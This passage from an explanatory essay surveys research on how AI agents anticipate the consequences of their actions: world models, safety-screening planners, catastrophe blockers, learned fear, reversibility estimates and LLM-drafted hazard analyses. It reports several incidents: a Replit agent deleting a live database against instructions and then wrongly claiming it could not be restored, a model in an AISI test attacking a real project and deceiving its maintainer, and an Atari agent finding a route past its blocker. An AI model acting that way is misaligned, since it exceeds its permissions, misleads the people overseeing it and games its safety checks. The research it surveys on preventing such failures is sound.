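In one of GPT-5.4's original plans, the robot handled raw bacon, then picked up bread without washing its hands, and left the stove on. With the foresight prompt, the robot handled the bread and cheese before the bacon and switched off the stove before serving.

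Lu and colleagues report that foresight reduced latent failures by up to 72% and irreversible ones by up to 75%. These figures count every failure, even when several occur in the same plan. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 1.03 irreversible failures per plan to 0.26, but the number of its plans with at least one irreversible failure fell by only 43%, from 28 to 16. The number of affected plans matters more when a single irreversible failure is enough to cause a disaster, and it rose slightly for two of the models.

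Tests with parts of the prompt show which instructions helped GPT-5.4. When the model only had to track the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.69, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only had to check for hazards, latent failures fell by half. Predicting the next state was therefore not enough to reduce latent failures, and the model also had to look for possible dangers in that state. The Baton Rouge operators, who did not realise that they were unbolting their valve, had the same difficulty.

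Feedback did not solve the problem either. In another kitchen test, GPT-5.4 received the result of each step, so it could change its plan when an action failed. Immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose from 1.11 per plan to nearly 2. The feedback contained no warning about contamination, and the extra actions created more opportunities for it. Operators get the same kind of misleading feedback when a dangerous shortcut works every day.

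The researchers wrote the kitchen's rules, so these results depend on what they chose to count as a failure. Some of the "irreversible" failures would also be easy to fix, since a cook who noticed the dirty board could throw the vegetables away, though noticing in time is difficult. Developers have released stronger models since the test, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Training agents to predict

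Prompting can only bring out knowledge that a model already has. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to add knowledge by training language models to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The models learned from more than ten million recorded interactions across seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones. In the team's own test, another language model compared each prediction with the real response. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. It scored only 37.8 at predicting search results, which depend on constantly changing web pages.

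Learning to predict also made a model better at acting. The team trained a smaller model to predict single responses, then tested it on long tasks without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

To find out why, the team looked for predictions in the model's written reasoning about what would happen next, and compared them with what did happen. Before the training, 69.9% of the predictions were correct, and afterwards 78.3% were.

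In one task, the agent had to make a mail server pass messages to a mailing list, but the server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent predicted that a routing rule would fix this because it expected the server to apply the rule before checking the address. The server checks the address first, and the agent kept trying variations on the same idea until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted the rejection, added the list to the server's table of known addresses and completed the task.

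The two percentages cover only the points at which the model stated a prediction, and the two versions did not make predictions about the same things. Part of the improvement could come from making easier predictions. About one prediction in five was also still wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting five steps in a row correctly would be

0.783⁵ ≈ 29%,

compared with 17% before the training. An agent that observes the real result after every step can correct itself as it goes. It loses that chance if one of the steps is irreversible.

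An agent can also practice in a world model, where its mistakes do no harm, as pilots do in flight simulators. The Qwen Team trained an agent in simulated environments and then tested it on MCPMark, a set of real tasks that use software tools. Training in ordinary simulations raised its score from 21.5% to 24.6%. The score rose to 33.8% when the team added targeted difficulties to the simulations, such as errors, incomplete results and operations that only partly succeeded. The pilots in Landman's study also benefited from varied practice.

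### Discarding unsafe predictions

In the basic loop, a high enough score for progress could outweigh a predicted disaster. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, distinguishes using a world model to choose among possible futures from using it to screen actions an agent has already proposed. Screening can give safety priority over progress.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) combines the two in a planner that simulates each proposed action for a fixed number of steps and discards it if any predicted step would break a safety rule. The planner then chooses the remaining action with the best predicted result. If none remain, it defers, which in practice would usually mean asking a person.

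Suppose an agent looks after a shop's server, whose disk is 90% full. The safety rules are that the disk must never be more than 95% full and that at least one backup must remain. The agent's planner covers the next three hours in one-hour steps.

| Proposed action | Disk after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 92% | 94% | 96% | Discard: disk too full in the third hour |
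| Compress the logs | 97% | 70% | 72% | Discard: compression first needs extra space |
| Delete all the backups | 60% | 62% | 64% | Discard: no backup left |
| Move old logs to another disk | 84% | 86% | 88% | Keep |

The planner moves the logs, although deleting the backups would free more space. A planner that checked only the final state would have allowed the compression, which would have overfilled the disk before it finished.

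If the other disk were unavailable, no action would remain and the planner would defer. Deferring would be safe only if somebody responded within about two hours, because the disk would keep filling. If the planner had simulated only the next two hours, it would have accepted doing nothing.

Madapathi tested the planner in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another. In a quarter of the test cases every proposed action was unsafe, so the correct choice was to defer. The most successful world model had a separate small predictor for each variable, based only on the variables that directly affect it. The table compares the rate of unsafe choices with this model and with the best of the others. The rates are rescaled so that 0 is the rate for a planner that uses the true rules of the system, and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing.

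| Test | Separate predictors | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action changes one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action changes two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action changes one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The difference in the second row is more interesting because no model was trained on actions that changed two variables. Separate predictors let a model work out a new combination from parts it has already learned.

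A score of 0.25 still leaves considerable danger. If the true rules led to unsafe choices 10% of the time and the assumption of no change led to them 34% of the time, which are both typical of these systems, the planner would choose unsafely in

10% + 0.25 × 24% = 16%

of cases. One reason is that it treats each prediction as exact. In the server example, it would accept a predicted 94% even if its predictions were often wrong by three points. A wider safety margin would help, at the price of deferring more often.

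Madapathi did not test language models, and the artificial systems suited the separate predictors unusually well. Madapathi has also withdrawn an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold safety improvement. The model in that version had learned no links between the variables. It did well because the test required only knowing that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. An agent can therefore pass a safety test without being able to predict any indirect consequences.

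Even a perfect simulator can give the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of changing lanes. A simulation may show that the change is safe because the blind spot is usually empty, but a driver can look to see whether a car is there. The proposed world model therefore also estimates the present state and how uncertain that estimate is, so that the agent can check before acting.

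In July 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, reported by Ars Technica, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent did not check and carried on as if it had worked. When the destination folder does not exist, the Windows command for moving a file renames it instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. The agent's plan would have worked if the folder had existed, and listing the contents of the disk would have shown that it did not.

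### Foreseeing harm and refraining from it

Also in July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. By his public account, he had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it with an ordinary rollback. Following his instruction would have prevented the deletion, even without a better prediction of the consequences.

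The UK AI Security Institute describes a clearer case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a security test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

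The model may have been able to predict the harm but failed to do so while working on the task. Sarter and Woods found a similar gap between knowledge and use in some airline pilots. Alternatively, the model may have predicted the harm, but the prediction had too little influence on what it did. Researchers could help separate these explanations by replaying the test with a prompt like SIMMER's, which requires a prediction and a hazard check before each action. If the attacks became rarer, the first explanation would look more likely. If the model predicted the harm each time and attacked anyway, stopping it would require something besides better foresight, such as a filter outside the model or a learned danger signal strong enough to change its choice.

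## Machines that check their own plans or learn caution

Designers can also make a machine more careful without having it predict the result of every action. A planning program can search its finished plan for weak points, as people do in a premortem. An agent can learn a danger signal from past catastrophes, or from a person who steps in to prevent them. Engineers can use a language model to draft the list of hazards that a team would otherwise write itself. These methods copy parts of human foresight and tend to miss the same problems that people do.

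### Finding what a plan depends on

Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, described how a planning program could look for weaknesses in its own plan. They based the method on research into anticipatory thinking in people. It has three steps:

1. Find facts that many steps of the plan need but few steps establish.
2. Find events that would make such a fact false while the plan still needs it.
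3. Add actions that reduce the damage those events would do.

In a plan for filling a tank, for example, the vent must stay open throughout pumping, but the operator opens it only once. Ice could block it halfway through, so the program might add a second check.

In the researchers' example, an agent crosses a grid to switch on beacons. After any move, the wind may blow it five squares west. If the agent passes over a sandpit, it gets stuck and needs three actions to dig itself out. Its plan contains eight moves, all of which require the fact "the agent can move" to be true. That fact is true at the start and no later step restores it, so the program records that eight steps use it and one thing establishes it. The program then searches its description of the world for events that would make the fact false. It finds four, because a gust after any of the first four moves would carry the agent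 into a pit.

The agent can protect itself by buying and packing a grappling hook, which adds two actions before the journey. The hook doesn't affect the wind, but the agent can use it to get out of a pit in one action.

Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer score this kind of preparation as

(events guarded against / events found) × (1 − cost of the precautions / loss they could prevent).

The agent guards against all four gusts, at a cost of two actions, and could avoid four lots of digging at three actions each. Its score is therefore

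4/4 × (1 − 2/12) ≈ 0.83,

where 1 would be perfect. This is slightly generous. Using the hook takes an action too, so it saves two actions per pit rather than three, and the score should be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The score leaves out how likely the events are because it is meant to measure preparation rather than prediction. But the agent needs those probabilities to decide whether to pack the hook. If each gust had a 10% chance, the hook would save 0.8 actions on average but require two. On average, it saves more actions than it requires only if the chance is above 25%.

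A more serious flaw is that the first part of the formula compares the agent's precautions only with the dangers the agent has found. An agent that noticed one gust and guarded against it would get full marks for that part, while one that guarded against all four gusts and also noticed a fifth danger it could do nothing about would get 4/5. For a similar reason, the hospital teams' lists of possible failures looked more complete than they were until somebody compared them with incident reports.

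The program can also find only events that somebody has included in its description of the world. If the description has no floods, the program will never pack a boat. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer worked through this one example and ran no experiments.

### When nobody supplies the list of risks

Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) address this gap in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*. They compare the AI systems of the time to a home insurer, who knows that houses burn and flood and has plenty of data on how often. In an open world, by contrast, new risks keep appearing, and an agent has to discover both the risks and the remedies.

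Two of their challenges concern what a self-driving car sees. It may misread an object, such as a faded stop sign. It may also identify every object correctly but misunderstand the scene. For example, if a lorry ahead is carrying traffic lights, the car might obey them and stop on a motorway. The researchers suggest collecting objects that cars have mislabelled on real roads and using a generator to produce many similar ones as tests. A second generator would put familiar objects in unusual places. These tests would cover more than an ordinary simulation does, but the first generator depends on errors that have already happened, and the second can only rearrange things somebody has recorded.

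The other two challenges use *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a computer game with more than 600 kinds of monster, in which death is permanent. Players have to prepare for a region before entering it, for instance by finding protection against poison before going into a snake pit, and a bad choice may do no visible harm until much later. So much can happen within five moves of a fight that predicting the most likely outcome is of little use. Amos-Binks and colleagues recommend guarding against the worst outcomes instead, which resembles AIChE's advice to assume that a severe accident happens even if nobody can find its cause. Their paper poses the challenges but does not solve them, and no AI system had mastered the game at the time.

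### Imitating a person who blocks mistakes

An agent may learn to recognise dangers even if it cannot list them. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, so it normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent such mistakes by having a person check the agent's actions before they took effect in three Atari games.

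A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while an agent learned to play it. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the rest of the training alone. They set it to block doubtful moves, accepting false alarms to avoid missing catastrophic ones.

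| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced the number but never brought it to zero. In Pong, this was because an agent that had learned to avoid the danger then saw almost no new examples of it, and gradually forgot what it had learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its chance of trying a catastrophic move varied between about one in a billion and 30%. Bainbridge described a similar problem in human operators, who lose skills that automation leaves them no chance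 to practise.

In Road Runner, an agent could benefit from the blocker's mistakes, because it could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level than by playing the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level.

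The blocker thus inherited the person's slips, and it was unreliable about dangers unlike those the person had shown it. Somebody also has to see enough catastrophes to teach it. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But an agent that had already learned some caution might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames. The same training would then take

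0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds ≈ 111 days

of continuous watching. The more careful the agent, the longer it takes to teach the blocker, just as operators of a reliable plant rarely see it fail. The researchers had also chosen catastrophes that a person could recognise and prevent at the last moment. Many mistakes in a chemical plant happen well before anyone can see the harm coming.

### Learned fear

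*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) dealt with forgetting by giving the agent a separate memory for danger. Each time the agent reached a catastrophe, the program stored the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A "fear model" was trained on equal numbers of both to estimate the probability *F* that a situation would soon lead to catastrophe. Because the dangerous examples stayed in storage, the fear model continued to train on them even when the agent no longer encountered them.

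The agent then learned to value an action as

reward + value of the best next action − λ × *F*,

where λ sets how much fear counts. Suppose that a step towards a cliff edge promises a total of 12 points and a step back promises 10. If the fear model puts the danger at 30% and 1%, and λ is 40, the values become

12 − 40 × 0.30 = 0 and 10 − 40 × 0.01 = 9.6,

so the agent steps back.

The researchers first tested this on a simple game in which a player earns more the higher they stand on a hill, but falls off if they go too far. An ordinary agent learned to avoid the edge, forgot, and kept falling. Agents with a fear model stopped falling. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the fear model on bad runs signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Storing the last 20 situations as dangerous gave an earlier and more gradual warning.

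Agents with a fear signal scored more points than ordinary agents in all three Atari games tested. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. The researchers suspect that the agents were trading lives for points, which suggests that a fear signal has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward.

Stronger fear can reduce an agent's reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with an accurate fear model, the average reward falls by at most λ × ε, where λ is the strength of the fear, ε is the probability that the best strategy is in a danger zone, and rewards run from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, an agent whose best strategy puts it in a danger zone 1% of the time loses at most 0.005. A surgical robot that has to work beside an artery half the time could lose up to 0.25.

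The method only needs someone to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but the agent cannot learn until catastrophes have happened. This makes the method better suited to video games than to reactors. An agent trained this way is like an industry that writes a rule after each accident. Its training gives it no particular reason to avoid a new kind of accident.

Recent work on danger signals for language-model agents aims to look further along a chain of actions. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a series of harmless-looking actions, such as opening a customer list, starting an email and attaching a file, can lead an agent into danger. Their guard keeps a compact summary of everything the agent has done, predicts how that summary will develop, and decides whether to intervene based on both the immediate hazard and the accumulated risk. Harm can also come from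 something an agent fails to do, such as removing a temporary password. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) proposes guard models that check for such unfulfilled obligations. People overlook omissions too, as the hospital teams did with missed doses.

### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent could be cautious about irreversible actions in general, without knowing which are harmful. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn which actions are irreversible without human labels. A program sees two moments from a recording and guesses which came first. The order is obvious if one shows a glass on a table and the other shows broken glass on the floor, but not if they show an open door and a closed door. If two moments always occur in the same order, there is probably an irreversible step between them. The program's score is near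 1 for such pairs and near 0.5 for pairs that occur equally often in both orders.

This method can mistake an operator's habit for a physical limit. If an operator always switches on a lamp before filling a tank and leaves it on, the recordings will make the lamp look impossible to switch off. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists this dependence on the agent's behaviour as one of four weaknesses of the method. The others are a fixed time window, a single threshold for every situation, and no means of undoing a bad step.

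A deeper limitation is that reversibility does not measure harm. Boiling an egg is irreversible but harmless, while opening a gas tap is easy to reverse but dangerous, because somebody may strike a match before it is closed. An estimate of reversibility is therefore more useful as a reason to stop and check than as a ban. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used it in this way, training a classifier to detect when a learning agent had reached an irreversible state. The agent could then ask a person to intervene, but only after it had taken the irreversible step.

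Sorstkins and colleagues replaced the guesses about order with a count of how often an agent gets back to the same situation within a set number of steps. They also added a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous position when a step turns out much worse than expected. Together, these changes reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a small grid world with a cliff. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, which shows the value of being able to undo a step, but this is not possible for failures such as a burst tank in a plant.

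#### Checking whether "undo" works

Language-model agents can often reverse their actions, because many of those actions change files and databases. Some systems from 2026 therefore work out how to reverse an action before anyone approves it. *POLAR* (2026) derives a sequence of recovery steps from a structured description of the tools and shows the steps to whoever must approve the action.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exactly restoring the state that existed before an agent acted. A complete record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from tools that only read data to tools whose effects nobody can undo, such as those that send messages to outsiders. About 62% of the tools fell into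 the first class and 21% into the last.

Their experiments show that an action that seems to undo a change can do damage. Restoring the saved copy of a file after an agent had edited it brought back the original text exactly, but also erased what a colleague had written since. The ICI operator made the same mistake by restoring the gas flow after the reactor had changed. A safer procedure for restoring the file compared the versions and merged them unless the edits overlapped.

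The classes are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the original class for only 75 of 148 tools. He put 67 of the others in a more cautious class, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change.

The researchers also applied their rules to recordings of agents at work, some of which had fallen for planted attacks. In 29 of those cases, they could identify the harmful action. Their rules would have required a person's approval for all 29, while a simple rule requiring approval before any change to data would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A request for a page can carry private data out, which is easy to overlook because fetching a page seems like reading. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules triggered only nine more approval requests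 than the simple rule, but each triggered about 1,900 in total. People who get that many requests may start approving them without thinking.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an irreversible step, only different tools can remove the resulting loss, not a better planner or model. This is nearly true by definition, but a better planner can still leave such a step until last, when the agent knows most. Waiting preserves what Arrow and Fisher called option value.

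### Language models that draft hazard analyses

Language models are trained on accounts of far more accidents than any engineer has read about, so they might suggest failures that a team would miss. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested this on a program that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had analysed it in earlier studies, one of which listed 290 possible failures. Team members, each in their own way, questioned four language models and collected 190 suggestions. They discarded 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed.

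The experts rated three of the 79 as high risks. In one, users skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. In another, everyone leaves the checking to somebody else, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws on a scan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, although they said their own procedures guarded against them. An earlier analysis had already listed skipped checks like those in the first risk, but attributed them to too much trust in automation.

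The models also scored the failures, without the experts looking at their scores.

| Average score for the 79 failures | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Probability | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of noticing | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Product of the three | 110 | 36 |

The threshold for a high risk was 125, so a team that relied on the models' scores would probably have had many more "urgent" problems to deal with. Experts can misjudge too. They rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as vague or implausible, but at Kegworth, passengers saw flames from the left engine and told nobody.

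Nair and colleagues removed every failure that experts had already listed, so the study does not show how many of the 290 the models would have missed. For the same reason, nobody can use capture-recapture to estimate how many failures are on neither list.

When language models work alone, the results are worse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant diagram and had each write a complete HAZOP. Every model scored above 86% on textual similarity to an expert's version, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, so even if 37% of them made sense, about 21 would have been wrong.

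The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling operators to check something. People often have the same weakness, as the ICI newsletter's complaint about missing protective equipment suggests. The study's models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones may well do better.

Studies of STPA have had similar results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought it might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method unaided, and found weaknesses in both. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports more success with a narrower task. A model worked through a checklist of ways each command could be unsafe, and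 people reviewed the results. A checklist suits a language model because the model does not get tired towards the end, as MacGregor suspected one HAZOP team did.

A model's suggestions still come from what people have written. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines what researchers wrote about possible harms in 35 AI papers. Many blamed any harm on malicious users or careless engineers, or considered only harm to companies and mass disasters. A model that learned from such statements could easily repeat their omissions.

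Accident records also have gaps. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) generates scenarios from voluntary reports by people in aviation. These mostly describe dangers that somebody noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented. The researchers also judged a scenario's realism by its resemblance to past events. They acknowledge that this penalises plausible accidents that have never happened, which are the ones a hazard analysis most needs to find.

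The tool that produces the analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found dangers that an ordinary analysis of the plant would miss. For example, the tool might email a report with unresolved errors, or somebody might influence the results by tampering with the system's description.

A team should probably make its own list before reading a language model's draft, as the radiotherapy experts did. A long, fluent draft could hide its gaps as effectively as the shortened fault trees did.
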